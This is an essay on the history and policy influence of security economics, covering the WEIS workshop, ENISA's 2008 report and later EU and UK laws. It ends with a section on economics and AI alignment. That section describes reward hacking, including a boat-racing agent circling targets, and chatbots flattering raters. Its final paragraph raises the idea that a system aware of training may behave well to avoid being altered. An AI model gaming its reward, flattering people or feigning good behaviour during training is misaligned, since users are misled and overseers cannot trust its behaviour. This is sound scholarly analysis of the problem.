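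Their boldest proposals would have changed who was liable for infected machines. An Internet provider can tell which of its customers' machines are infected, because those machines send out spam and attacks. Small and medium-sized providers have a reason to disconnect them, since other networks may refuse their email if they don't, but large providers can ignore the problem. Anderson and his colleagues wanted a fixed scale of damages for any provider that was slow to remove an infected machine after a request. Customers could insist on being reconnected if they accepted full liability. If the infected machines were all one brand of television, the provider could recover its money from the maker, which would have had to certify that the product was secure by default. The cost would then fall on the maker, which was best placed to prevent the problem.

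The team reported that almost all the proposals had wide support at the Brussels meeting. ENISA's web page for the report, *Security Economics and the Internal Market* (2008), repeats this claim almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

### What became of the recommendations

The table compares eleven of the recommendations with what happened later. A close match in content doesn't show that the report caused the measure.

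| Recommendation in 2008 | Later measure | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notification in every sector | Telecoms firms only in 2009, then all sectors under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 | Close |
| Published statistics on electronic fraud | Payment Services Directive of 2015, under which payment firms report fraud data to regulators | Fairly close |
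| ENISA figures on spam and attacks from each Internet provider | No regular publication | None |
| Damages against providers that leave infected machines connected | No EU law | None |
| Networked equipment secure by default | Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, with most duties due from December 2027 | Close |
| Responsible disclosure of flaws, and liability for unpatched software | Disclosure rules in the Cyber Resilience Act, and a 2024 directive that extends product liability to software | Partial |
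| Free security patches, separate from new features | Cyber Resilience Act, which requires separate patches where technically feasible | Close |
| Common procedures for disputes over electronic payments | Payment Services Directive of 2015 | Partial |
| Research on failures at Internet exchange points, where networks connect | ENISA report of 2011 | Close |
| Ratification of the Cybercrime Convention by the 15 member states that had not done so | Ratification by most of them since | Close |
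| An EU body for co-operation on cybercrime, modelled on NATO | European Cybercrime Centre at Europol, 2013 | Partial |

The other four covered abusive online marketing, consumer law, the security risks of relying on one dominant supplier, and laws that accidentally hamper security researchers.

The EU adopted neither of the two measures aimed at Internet providers. This may be because they would have put new costs on an organised industry, while the benefits would have been spread among millions of people who would hardly have noticed them. The damages scheme may also have failed because it was the least tested idea on the list.

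### Breach notification before the ENISA report

A breach notification law makes an organisation tell people when someone has wrongly obtained their data. California passed the first American one in September 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. It covered a person's name together with a social security number, a driving licence number, or a card number and its password. Companies usually didn't have to tell anyone if the lost data were encrypted, which gave them a reason to encrypt.

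When Anderson and his colleagues wrote, at least 34 other states had followed California in requiring companies to disclose data breaches. They liked these laws because regulators didn't have to spell out how companies should protect data. The prospect of embarrassment would give companies much of the incentive to protect it. After criminals obtained 163,000 credit reports from the data broker ChoicePoint, its share price fell substantially and the regulator fined it $15 million.

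The laws also produced data. Reported breaches in the United States rose sharply after 2004, and the share attributed to hacking fell from more than half in 2003 to 15% in 2007. Anderson noted in his memoir that the laws helped to create a market for cyber-insurance, because the cost of writing to five million customers is big enough to interest insurers.

He also wrote that the Commission had "eventually adopted" the breach notification recommendation, which by 2012 appeared in Articles 31 and 32 of the draft GDPR. He was right about the draft, which EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)11* (2012) dates to 25 January 2012. An analysis by the think tank cep lists the two articles as duties to notify the regulator and the people affected. The two articles became Articles 33 and 34 of the final law.

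However, the Commission had proposed breach notification before ENISA hired anyone to write the report. The European Parliament's *Electronic communications* records that the Commission's plans for reviewing telecoms law already included a duty to notify certain breaches. The Commission published those plans in June 2006, arguing on economic grounds that the duty would encourage providers to invest in security without officials having to micro-manage them. Staff at the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, offered the Commission their own experience of such laws. The Commission made its formal proposal on 13 November 2007, a month before the Brussels meeting.

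### Extending the duty beyond telecoms

The report could still have persuaded the EU to cover more than telecoms companies. Anderson and his colleagues argued for wider coverage with a case from their own city. In October 2007, somebody found a device attached to a Cambridge cash machine to copy cards and film people typing their PINs. Local customers could hear the police warning on the radio and check their accounts. A German visitor who went home the next day would probably not have heard it, and his bank would probably have held him liable because his card had a chip.

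Under a law like California's, the bank that ran the machine would have had to warn everyone who had used it. The Commission's proposal would have helped only if the machine had belonged to a phone company. British banks said it would be inconvenient to contact other banks' customers, although their American branches were already complying with such laws.

The best evidence of the ENISA report's influence is an opinion by the European Data Protection Supervisor (2008), who advises EU institutions on privacy law. In April 2008, a month after ENISA published the report, the Supervisor cited it in a footnote on the benefits of breach notification. Beside the footnote, the Supervisor wrote that there had long been "a shortage of hard data about information security failures", a phrase that also appears in the report's first recommendation. The Supervisor regretted that the Commission had left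 online banks and health services out of the notification duty, and hoped that it might eventually apply to everyone who holds personal data.

But the Supervisor already favoured making all holders of personal data report breaches. The opinion traces the idea to his earlier opinions, including one from July 2007, before ENISA awarded the contract. The footnote also supports a passage on why notification is useful, not the later passage on extending it beyond telecoms. The report probably gave him a better argument for the policy.

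The European Parliament voted on 24 September 2008 to extend the breach notification duty to online services. EDRi's *Data breach notification* (2008) reports that a later Commission proposal again limited it to telecoms operators. Dark Reading's *EU Agency Explores Ways to Protect Citizens' Privacy* (2008) reports that a separate ENISA working group also asked for a comprehensive law that November. The directive that the EU passed in November 2009 still covered only telecoms, and member states had until May 2011 to write it into national law. At that stage, the EU had not adopted the recommendation from Anderson's team that might have made the most difference.

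ENISA assessed the costs and benefits of notification in *Economic Efficiency of Security Breach Notification*, part of its 2011 programme on the "Economics of Security". In 2012 it published a further report, with sections on asymmetric information and software liability. The agency had evidently adopted the field's ideas, though it could only advise the Commission.

The GDPR extended breach notification to every sector, as Anderson and his colleagues had asked. Companies must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The team also wanted a central clearing house where journalists, investors and researchers could find even the smallest breaches. The GDPR doesn't require regulators to publish the notices they receive, so it does more to warn victims than to give researchers data.

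Europe would probably have had a breach law without the report, because American states had already tried the idea and the Commission had proposed it in 2006. At most, the report strengthened the case for covering every sector, which the Supervisor, the Parliament and ENISA's working group also argued for.

### Advising against regulation in 2011

In 2008 the team asked ENISA to sponsor research on what happens when an Internet exchange point fails. ENISA commissioned a broader study, *Resilience of the Internet Interconnection Ecosystem* (2011), from a group that included Anderson and Clayton. The group examined whether the companies that run the Internet's networks had enough reason to guard against a large-scale failure or an attack by a hostile state.

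The group had two main worries. The first was that companies might not use the security features engineers were developing for BGP, the system networks use to tell one another where to send traffic. A company that switched them on would pay the cost, while much of the benefit would go to others. The second was consolidation. About twenty large companies had once kept the Internet running, and none had been indispensable. Price competition had since led to takeovers, and one company, Level 3, was carrying almost a third of the traffic that networks pay others to carry.

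The group nevertheless concluded that it was too early to regulate, and advised governments to monitor the problem and fund more research. This makes the group more credible, because advisers who saw market failures everywhere and always proposed a law would be easy to dismiss.

On his Economics and Security Resource Page, Anderson states that this report "has been adopted as European policy". He doesn't say which body adopted it or when. The claim is hard to test because the report advised waiting, so the lack of a law doesn't show whether the EU followed the advice or never read it. In 2016 the EU began regulating the security of important exchange points, in a directive covering essential services.

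### British ministers and Parliament

Britain's government at first rejected a breach-notification law. In 2007, after an inquiry into personal Internet security, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee recommended that Britain pass one without waiting for the EU. The committee also wanted electronic payments to carry the protection that bank customers had enjoyed since the nineteenth century.

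Anderson and his colleagues wrote in the ENISA report that research on bank liability had led the committee to recommend tighter regulation, and they cited the inquiry in support of a breach law. But Clayton, one of the report's four authors, had been the committee's specialist adviser. His appointment is good evidence that researchers could reach Parliament directly. It also means that the committee's agreement with the researchers was not independent.

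The government said no, though it also disliked the Commission's telecoms-only plan. That November it admitted losing the child benefit records of 25 million people. Even then, according to Out-Law News' *European Commission plans security breach notification law*, the Information Commissioner's Office warned that a badly drafted general law could backfire, because people who received too many notices would stop paying attention. Anderson and his colleagues had seen a related problem in America, where some companies hid the notice among marketing material and many recipients were puzzled. They proposed minimum standards of clarity and practical advice in every notice, which would make notices less confusing but not reduce their number. Britain had no breach law covering every sector until the GDPR took effect.

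The Ministry of Defence asked for the 2012 study of cybercrime costs after Detica's estimate met what Anderson calls "widespread derision". The study advised spending more on policing, but Anderson doesn't mention any official reply to that advice in his memoir.

He did complain that the police got only £20 million, or about 3%, of an extra £650 million that the government set aside for cyber-security from 2011 to 2015. He gives no source for these figures, and other recipients of the money may also have helped to investigate crime. The government had also planned this spending before the study came out in 2012, so the £20 million reflects ministers' priorities before they read its advice. The police share of the next budget, from 2016 onwards, would be a better test of the study's influence.

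In 2016 the British culture department, which was responsible for cyber-security in the wider economy, reviewed regulation and incentives and decided against general security rules beyond the GDPR. By January 2022, after another review, the government was consulting on tighter rules for companies that run other firms' computer systems. Officials had asked the same question as the researchers at WEIS, whether firms have enough reason to protect others, and had moved towards regulation.

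### Newer laws that resemble the old advice

Since April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has barred makers of consumer products that connect to the Internet from using the same default password on every device. The Act also requires them to provide a contact for people who find flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. This last rule reduces asymmetric information, since shoppers can now compare products by update period, which they could not see before.

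The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring products to be secure by default. Patches must be free and, where technically feasible, separate from new features. Most manufacturers may assess their own products. Anderson and his colleagues proposed this in 2008, and thought self-certification would be enough if vendors were liable when a certificate was wrong.

Neither law cites academic research, but laws seldom do. Officials are more likely to cite it in the impact assessments and consultation papers that come before a law, and nobody seems to have traced the 2008 recommendations through those papers. The timing also has a simpler explanation. In 2016 criminals took over huge numbers of badly protected cameras and video recorders and used them to knock major websites offline, so even legislators who had never heard of WEIS could see that such devices needed to be safer.

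The same caution applies to current British plans. In July 2025 ministers confirmed that they intended to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The ban responds to an externality, because a victim who pays gets its data back but also funds the gang's next attack. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced that November, would regulate data centres and IT service companies and tighten incident reporting. Security economics could have led to both measures, but so could common sense and a few bad incidents.

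### Doctoral graduates in government

Research can also reach government when researchers take jobs there. In 2012 Anderson wrote that people with doctorates in security economics had "influential jobs in the White House and elsewhere", but he named nobody. One clear example is his former student Andy Ozment, who had counted software bugs to settle the dispute over disclosure. Ozment held cyber-security posts at the White House and in 2014 became an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Lorrie Cranor, who founded SOUPS and had published at WEIS, was already a professor when she served as the Federal Trade Commission's chief technologist in 2016.

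Allan Friedman, who helped chair WEIS three times, is a better example of someone whose government work matched the field's ideas. At the Commerce Department and later at the government's cyber-security agency, he promoted the "software bill of materials", a list of the components inside a program. When somebody finds a flaw in a common component, a buyer with the list can check at once whether a product contains that component. The list again addresses asymmetric information, and the Cyber Resilience Act now requires manufacturers to draw one up.

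The effect of these appointments is harder to check than the appointments themselves. Ozment also had technical training, and the White House might have hired him for that alone. Friedman's project might have gone ahead under someone else. Still, a graduate who works in government for years can raise an idea whenever a suitable law comes up, while people who write a report often have only one chance.

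Researchers who stay at their universities can also build contacts with policymakers. In *Alice Hutchings*, a case study for Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, Hutchings described meeting policymakers through the centre's programmes while she was deputy director of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. She valued reaching beyond the "usual suspects" and learning which problems were pressing in government. She named no policy that had changed as a result, but the meetings helped her tell officials about data they could use.

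### How strong the evidence is for each claim

An official document that cites the research is better evidence of influence on policy than a researcher's recollection. A commissioned study shows that a government wanted advice, but not that it followed the advice. The table lists the best-supported claims first.

| Claim | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The 2008 report supported the case for breach notification | The European Data Protection Supervisor's footnote | Cited in an official text |
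| EU officials wanted advice from security economists | ENISA's 2008 and 2011 reports | Commissioned by government |
| Researchers advised Parliament | Clayton's role in the 2007 Lords inquiry | Official appointment |
| Britain's Ministry of Defence asked for the 2012 cost study | The researchers' own accounts | Asserted by authors |
| The 2008 report led to the GDPR's breach rules | Anderson's memoir, with earlier Commission plans pointing the other way | Asserted by authors, and doubtful as stated |
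| The EU adopted the 2011 resilience report as policy | Anderson's web page | Asserted by authors, with no details |
| The 2008 report shaped the Cyber Resilience Act | Similar provisions sixteen years later | Resemblance only |

More evidence could still move some claims up the table. The officials who drafted the GDPR's breach articles could say whether they had read the ENISA report, and the impact assessments for the newer laws list their sources.

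## Checking whether economists joined and what the meetings changed

Anderson and Varian filled much of the first WEIS with people who had already written about economics and security, so a lively meeting in 2002 showed only that people were already working on the subject. To show that a workshop built a field, an organiser needs evidence that people did research they would not otherwise have done. For security economics, that evidence would be economists with no earlier interest in security taking it up and continuing to work on it.

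Authorship is a better measure of whether economists joined the field than attendance or keynote speeches, because a paper takes months to write. Anderson put attendance at over 100 by 2012, but that figure includes curious visitors as well as people who changed career. WEIS has also attracted distinguished economists as keynote speakers, including Eric Zitzewitz, who spoke in 2013 on forensic economics, the use of economic data to detect wrongdoing. But a keynote takes an afternoon, and Zitzewitz wrote none of the 2022 or 2026 papers.

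### Who writes the papers

Nobody seems to have published a study tracing WEIS's papers, authors and citations. Anyone can count the names in the programmes, but counting disciplines is harder. WEIS (2006) and WEIS's *Accepted Papers* (2026) listed authors without their employers. WEIS (2012) gave institutions but not departments, so an economist and a cryptographer at Carnegie Mellon can't be told apart. The 2013 programme and WEIS's *Accepted Papers* (2022) name a few departments and institutes.

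The table below counts people who wrote accepted papers and leaves out panellists and keynote speakers. It counts each person once per year. The last column counts only people whose printed affiliation is an economics department, an economics institute or a central bank.

| Workshop | Papers | Authors | Authors with an economics affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 30 | 61 | Not listed |
| 2012 | 20 | 61 | 0 |
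| 2013 | 20 | 54 | 2 |
| 2022 | 16 | 42 | 4 |
| 2026 | 20 | 50 | Not listed |

The rise from zero to four is too small to rely on, though it looks encouraging. The two authors in 2013 worked at an institute for competition economics in Düsseldorf. Of the four in 2022, two worked at Federal Reserve Banks, one belonged to the Centre for Economic Policy Research, and one was in the defence economics department of a Swiss military academy. If two or three people had listed their affiliations differently, the trend would have disappeared.

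The rule also misses many economists. Martin Gaynor, a health economist, presented a paper in 2012 on whether hospitals that face more competition protect patients' data better, but the programme lists him only under Carnegie Mellon. The 2022 programme likewise lists Michael Riordan, an economist at Columbia, only under his university. The 2006 programme gives no affiliation for Jan Bouckaert and Hans Degryse, the economists who compared opt-in and opt-out privacy rules. Economists wrote papers for each of the five workshops, but we can't tell from the programmes whether their share grew. That would require looking up the post each author held at the time.

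Economists were evidently willing to present at the workshop, but few chaired it. The WEIS archive lists 23 people who chaired or co-chaired the 17 meetings from 2002 to 2018. Only three were clearly economists: Varian in 2002, and Gert Wagner and Nicola Jentzsch of DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, in 2012. Gordon and Loeb came from accounting, and most of the others came from computing, information systems or policy.

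The lists are better at showing whether the same people keep presenting at a workshop. Nine of the 61 authors in 2012 had also presented in 2006. Only three people, Acquisti, Tyler Moore and Kanta Matsuura of the University of Tokyo, had papers in both 2006 and 2026. At least 46 of the 50 authors in 2026 were new since 2006, so WEIS has not survived by bringing back the same people. But 52 of the 61 authors from 2006 had no paper in 2012. Some of them may have presented in between, but others probably wrote one paper on security and returned to their main subject.

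A field needs some people to stay and train others, and a few did. In 2006 Moore was a Cambridge student who presented a paper and maintained the workshop's website. In 2026 he co-wrote two papers and ran the rump session. Matsuura co-wrote papers in 2006, 2012 and 2026, with a different first author each time. Michel van Eeten of Delft University of Technology co-wrote one paper in 2012, one in 2013 and three in 2026, each of the last three with a different first author. Their groups are good evidence that the subject can support careers, although all three men work closer to computing or policy than to economics.

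New posts and doctorates are harder to count. Pankow and colleagues report that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has hosted or trained over 50 staff, doctoral students, visitors and interns, and that its former members have gone on to at least eleven universities. Their backgrounds include economics, but the review does not give the number of economists. WEIS publishes no list of its authors' students or of jobs advertised in security economics.

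### Papers that cross disciplines

The best sign of a combined field is a paper that neither economists nor computer scientists could have written alone. Neil Gandal, an economist at Tel Aviv University, has written several with Moore, a computer scientist. In 2022 they and two co-authors, including Riordan, examined whether security precautions reduced incidents at Israeli companies. In 2026 they and three co-authors followed companies over time to see whether an attack changed their security spending. This work needs economists to separate cause from coincidence and computer scientists to judge what counts as a precaution or an attack. Gandal and Moore's continued collaboration is also stronger evidence of a combined field than a shared panel would be.

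A meeting's programme is an unreliable guide to how many papers combined economics and computer science. In 2012, nine of the 20 papers had authors from more than one institution, but a paper by two computer scientists at different universities isn't interdisciplinary. Counting by institution would include Gandal's work with Moore but miss a paper by an economist and an engineer at the same university. One person can also work in both disciplines, as Böhme does.

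Some workshop papers have reached economics journals. In 2006, Ashish Arora and three co-authors presented a study of how competition affects how quickly vendors release patches, and *Information Economics and Policy* published it in 2010. Bouckaert and Degryse published their comparison of privacy rules in the *Journal of Institutional and Theoretical Economics* in 2013. Both journals are respectable specialist publications outside the top five. Both papers changed titles between the workshop and the journal, so a search for the workshop title would miss the published version. The workshop is easier to trace through computing sources, since *WEIS 2006*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists all 30 papers from that year.

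Economists now also write about security in their own outlets. In *The economics of cyber risk*, Abrardi, Comino and Grassini (2025) surveyed the literature and classified their article with the codes that economists use for information, software and the behaviour of firms. The survey doesn't show how many of the researchers it covers came to the subject through WEIS, but the growth of privacy economics outside the workshop suggests that many didn't.

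### Doubts from practitioners

Richard Bejtlich, who ran a large company's response to computer intrusions, first attended WEIS in 2010 and described it in *Brief Thoughts on WEIS 2010*, a post on his blog, TaoSecurity. He enjoyed himself and said he had come to see the "big brains" in the audience, among them Anderson, Varian and Schneier, but he wasn't sure he would return.

Bejtlich's main complaint was that researchers seemed to start with their tools and then look for data to use them on. In several talks, the speaker was soon explaining an analytical technique, and the security problem was "several slides back". He particularly objected to research that measured attacks on open-source software by counting raw alerts from intrusion detection systems. These programs raise an alarm whenever network traffic looks suspicious, and the analysts who check the alarms know that a single one proves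 little. He thought some researchers should spend time in a working security team before they published.

This is a serious criticism because security economics claims to explain real failures, though it is one visitor's reaction to one meeting, and an academic workshop does not exist mainly to please practitioners. A commenter on the post also worried that lawmakers might rely on irrelevant results. Another, who had evidently been to several meetings, replied that practitioners had not solved the field's basic problems either, because their employers pay them to fix whatever is urgent.

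The same reader supplied some of the most useful evidence against WEIS. He said that almost nobody from the insurance industry took part regularly, that companies he had asked to join a research project could not say who would approve it, and that everyone feared the lawyers. The 2009 meeting discussed how to work better with industry, but the organisers in 2010 chose more papers and less discussion. He added that many researchers worked on security economics "on the side", because interdisciplinary work mostly did not help an academic career. He was an anonymous commenter, but his last point fits what Heckman and Moktan found about tenure in economics.

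The organisers have since responded to part of this. Insurers became regular speakers, and in 2026 WEIS held a 90-minute panel on putting theory into practice, with speakers from two insurance businesses, a security company and a law firm. The panel's description included a promise to "move beyond abstract models", which suggests that the organisers thought the old complaint still had some merit. Researchers have also kept returning to the Gordon-Loeb model, which its inventors built without data. It appeared in the titles of papers in 2006, 2012 and 2026. One of the two 2026 papers on it did apply the model to a new security rating system from Japan's economy ministry, which is closer to what Bejtlich wanted.

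The workshop had a chance to examine its record in 2012, when its programme set aside 45 minutes for "Ten Years of WEIS", chaired by Acquisti. Schneier's talk was called "Maybe We Spend Too Much?" and Anderson's was "No, We Don't Spend Enough!" Judging by these titles, two founders debated how much the world should spend on security, and nobody presented figures on who had joined the field.

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's survey of its data users is less encouraging. Of the 36 people who gave a discipline, 17 were computer scientists, five were criminologists, five chose cybersecurity and two were psychologists. The remaining seven fell under "other", and the reviewers list seven fields for them, including economics, so there was probably one economist among the 36. An economist was also among the twelve people interviewed. Few people answered the survey, and an economist might prefer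 bank records or company accounts to posts from hacking forums. Even so, economists made very little use of free data that Anderson's own university had collected.

### What controlled studies of meetings have found

None of these measures shows what would have happened without WEIS. Gandal and Moore might have met elsewhere, and Acquisti might have studied privacy anyway, since Varian was already working with him. Researchers have answered this kind of question for other meetings by using chance events and experiments.

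Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting at the last minute, after the programme was complete. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the cancellation to measure how the meeting affected collaboration. Using data on 17,467 academics, they compared the change in how often people on the programme wrote articles together, from before the cancellation to after it, with the same change among political scientists whose meeting had gone ahead. The cancellation reduced a person's likelihood of co-writing an article with another participant by 16%.

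That is a real effect from a few days' conversation, but an organiser could not detect it in the figures for a single small workshop. If 10 of 100 participants would normally write a paper with someone else from the meeting, a 16% reduction would leave 8.4. Chance alone would change the count by about three either way from one year to the next, so the organiser could not tell whether the meeting had been useful. Campos and his colleagues could measure the difference only because they had data on thousands of people.

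Their study is a limited guide to WEIS. The participants were political scientists who already shared methods, journals and a professional association. A mixed workshop might have a larger effect, because economists and security engineers have fewer other chances to meet, or a smaller one, because they find it harder to write a paper together once they have met. The study also covers only one cancelled year, and a series that people attend for a decade could have larger effects.

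*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at Harvard Medical School. The researchers randomly assigned scientists interested in a grant competition to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work, so whether two scientists met did not depend on their interests. Meeting raised the probability that a pair would apply for a grant together by 75%.

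A 75% increase would add few collaborations at a workshop, because few pairs work together to begin with. A workshop of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs. If one pair in a thousand would have worked together anyway, that makes about five, and a 75% increase would add fewer than four more, even if everybody met everybody else in a session as good as Harvard's. Collaboration was also unusually easy in the experiment, since the scientists worked for the same institution and there was money to apply for. The experiment measured applications, which are only an early step towards published discoveries.

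The experiment still strongly suggests that economists and security engineers in different buildings miss many more suitable partners than scientists at one medical school do. The seat-swapping at the first SHB was a similar attempt to make strangers meet, but nobody seems to have compared the pairs that met with those that did not.

Meeting someone is a smaller step than changing what one studies. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. Myers studied US National Institutes of Health grants for research on specified topics, and measured how the decision to apply depended on the money on offer and the topic's distance from a scientist's earlier work. More money made scientists more likely to apply, but even a small change of direction took a substantial amount. Myers also found that these grants may attract more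 productive scientists, whose work could be worth more than the extra cost.

Economists might change direction more easily than biomedical scientists, whose laboratories and staff tie them to a topic. But a junior economist who takes up security has less time to write an article for a top-five journal, and a research grant does not make up for that. WEIS has offered very little money beyond travel grants for students. Myers's result therefore suggests that WEIS mostly attracted people whose work was already close to security, as its first programme did.

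### How much credit WEIS deserves

Several other changes would have produced more research on the economics of security even if nobody had met in Berkeley. As crime moved online, governments and companies wanted to know what it cost and who should pay. The officials who asked for the 2012 cost study and the insurers hit by ransomware would have needed researchers anyway.

Public funding for security research also grew after the attacks of September 2001. In November 2002, six months after the first WEIS, the US Congress passed the Cyber Security Research and Development Act, which authorised roughly $900 million over five years for research and training. Not all authorised money is spent, and most of this was meant for technical work. But the funding gave more people a reason to study security, and some of them were bound to ask about incentives. By 2006 the sponsors of WEIS included a national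 research consortium on infrastructure protection. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the money reached economists.

Privacy economics offers a rough comparison. It had plenty of data and new rules to study, and it reached top-five journals largely without WEIS. Security economics had a yearly meeting but far less open data, and it attracted fewer economists. The two subjects differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that usable data and a current policy question attract economists more than a workshop does.

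The founders' influence is the hardest to separate from the workshop's effect, because they ran the workshop and trained some of its best contributors. Anderson supervised both Ozment and Moore, and chaired or co-chaired three of the first five meetings. He also chaired the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a think tank that co-sponsored the 2006 meeting. A talented supervisor with a good question would have produced some of these careers without the workshop.

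WEIS most clearly deserves credit for work that arguments at its meetings led to, such as Ozment's bug count after the dispute between Rescorla and Telang, and the cost study's caution about surveys after Florêncio and Herley's paper. Those exchanges needed people from different backgrounds to meet, with enough time between meetings to do the research. There were few of them, and almost everyone involved already worked on security. WEIS probably made a small group of researchers more productive and more careful than they would have been separately, but there is little evidence that it turned many economists into security researchers.

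## What economists already contribute to AI alignment

Economists write a great deal about AI, mostly about its effects on the economy. A much smaller group works on AI alignment. The two groups are easy to confuse, so someone organising a meeting on alignment could end up inviting mostly economists who study wages rather than alignment.

### The economics of advanced AI

Most economic research on AI is about growth, jobs, inequality and public finance. The NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* collects sixteen studies of what happens when machines can think as well as people, or better. They cover topics such as innovation, employment and the concentration of power, and some consider whether AI could threaten human survival.

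*We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026) announced a statement organised by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed it. They warned that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They asked for more research on AI's economic effects and for policies that help AI complement workers. The announcement doesn't mention alignment.

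The two bodies of work meet in places. Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, and the economist Andrew Koh wrote a chapter, partly about alignment, for the NBER volume. The question closest to security economics, whether AI developers bear the cost of the harm their systems cause, also involves both. Competition makes this question more pressing because it gives developers a reason to hurry.

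### Reward as an incomplete contract

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for what it does and adjusts its behaviour to get more. The reward function sets how much reward each action receives in each situation. The AI company OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

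Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would state what the agent earns for every action in every possible situation, and would align the agent's interests perfectly with the principal's. Nobody can write such a contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons.

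| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every situation | Designers can't either |
| Drafting more terms costs time and effort | So does designing a fuller reward |
| A court could not observe or verify the behaviour | No known training method can teach the behaviour |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | Designers expect to revise the reward |

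On this view, flawed rewards are normal, and the designer's task is to find the best imperfect one. Economists have studied the same problem in contracts since the 1970s.

People manage with incomplete contracts because laws and social norms fill the gaps. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. A rule against breaking things would not be enough, because breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes held medical equipment that someone needed urgently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjectured that any robust solution would let the AI consult outside norms, as the worker does.

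They also borrowed an idea about ownership. When a contract can't cover what matters, it can be best to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the full results of her decisions. For an AI system that tags photographs on a social network, the equivalent might be a reward that also reflects advertising revenue, staff recruitment and bad publicity. But each of these measures is imperfect, so a broader reward brings the system's incentives closer to the company's interests without fully matching them.

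Researchers have taken up the comparison faster than they have produced results based on it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2018 work mostly conceptual, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes its implications for language models as still underexplored.

### Ten hours and two tasks

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why paying people for what can be measured may make things worse.

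An agent has ten hours to divide between a task that her employer can measure and one that he can't. The output of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour achieves more than the tenth. The employer values both outputs equally. So does the agent, out of professional pride, but she also earns a bonus *p* for each unit of measured output. If she spends *m* hours on the measured task and *u* on the other, she chooses them to maximise

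(1 + *p*)√*m* + √*u*, with *m* + *u* = 10

At the best split, another minute is worth the same to her on either task, which gives *m*/*u* = (1 + *p*)².

| Bonus *p* | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Measured output | Unmeasured output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Raising the bonus from zero to two increases output on the measured task by 34%, but the employer loses about 11% of the total, before paying the bonus. An employer who looks only at the measured task won't notice the loss. In Holmström and Milgrom's own example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better.

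In the example, any bonus is harmful because the agent's hours are fixed. If a bonus also leads people to work longer, a moderate one may be worthwhile. Effort on one task can also make another easier. A teacher who improves her pupils' reading for a test may find it easier to teach them everything else. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes these complements from substitutes, where effort on one task makes the other harder.

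Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the argument to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for letting other drivers merge. A strong reward for arriving quickly could make the car stop letting them merge, so the designer may do better to weaken that reward.

Wang and Huang (2026) turned the comparison into a formal model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. In their model a number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives an AI system's behaviour. If λ is one half and the designer values both tasks equally, the system faces the same problem as the agent above, with the reward in place of the bonus.

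They proved that the system will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses, provided every task gets some effort and effort is equally productive across tasks. They also used the model to explain why chatbots flatter people. People who rate answers can struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing but wrong one, so the reward gives too much weight to pleasing them.

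The proof shows the direction of the distortion but not its size. If λ is 0.1 and the reward on the measured task equals its true value, the system moves only half an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one, and the designer loses about 0.1% of the total. Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug, but under their model it may be trivial in some systems and serious in others.

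Their rule that a measured task gets too little effort whenever its reward is below its true value is also wrong. In the ten-hour example with λ at one half, halving the reward from 1 to 0.5 still leaves the measured task with 6.9 hours, more than the ideal five. Because hours are limited, the split depends on the tasks' relative weights, and the unmeasured task's weight has fallen even more.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If their budgets grow only in proportion to the number of tools, evaluators will check a share of possible faults that falls towards zero. But many pairs may hardly matter, and one test of the finished work can catch faults in several pairs at once, so the share checked is a poor measure of the harm.

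### Where an AI system differs from an employee

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, pay changes which actions benefit the agent but not what she wants, whereas training changes the AI system itself. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that developers can alter an AI's objectives in response to its earlier behaviour, which most economic models don't allow. Employers have no such remedy. But a system that can tell it is in training may behave well to avoid being altered, in which case its good behaviour is poor evidence of its aims.

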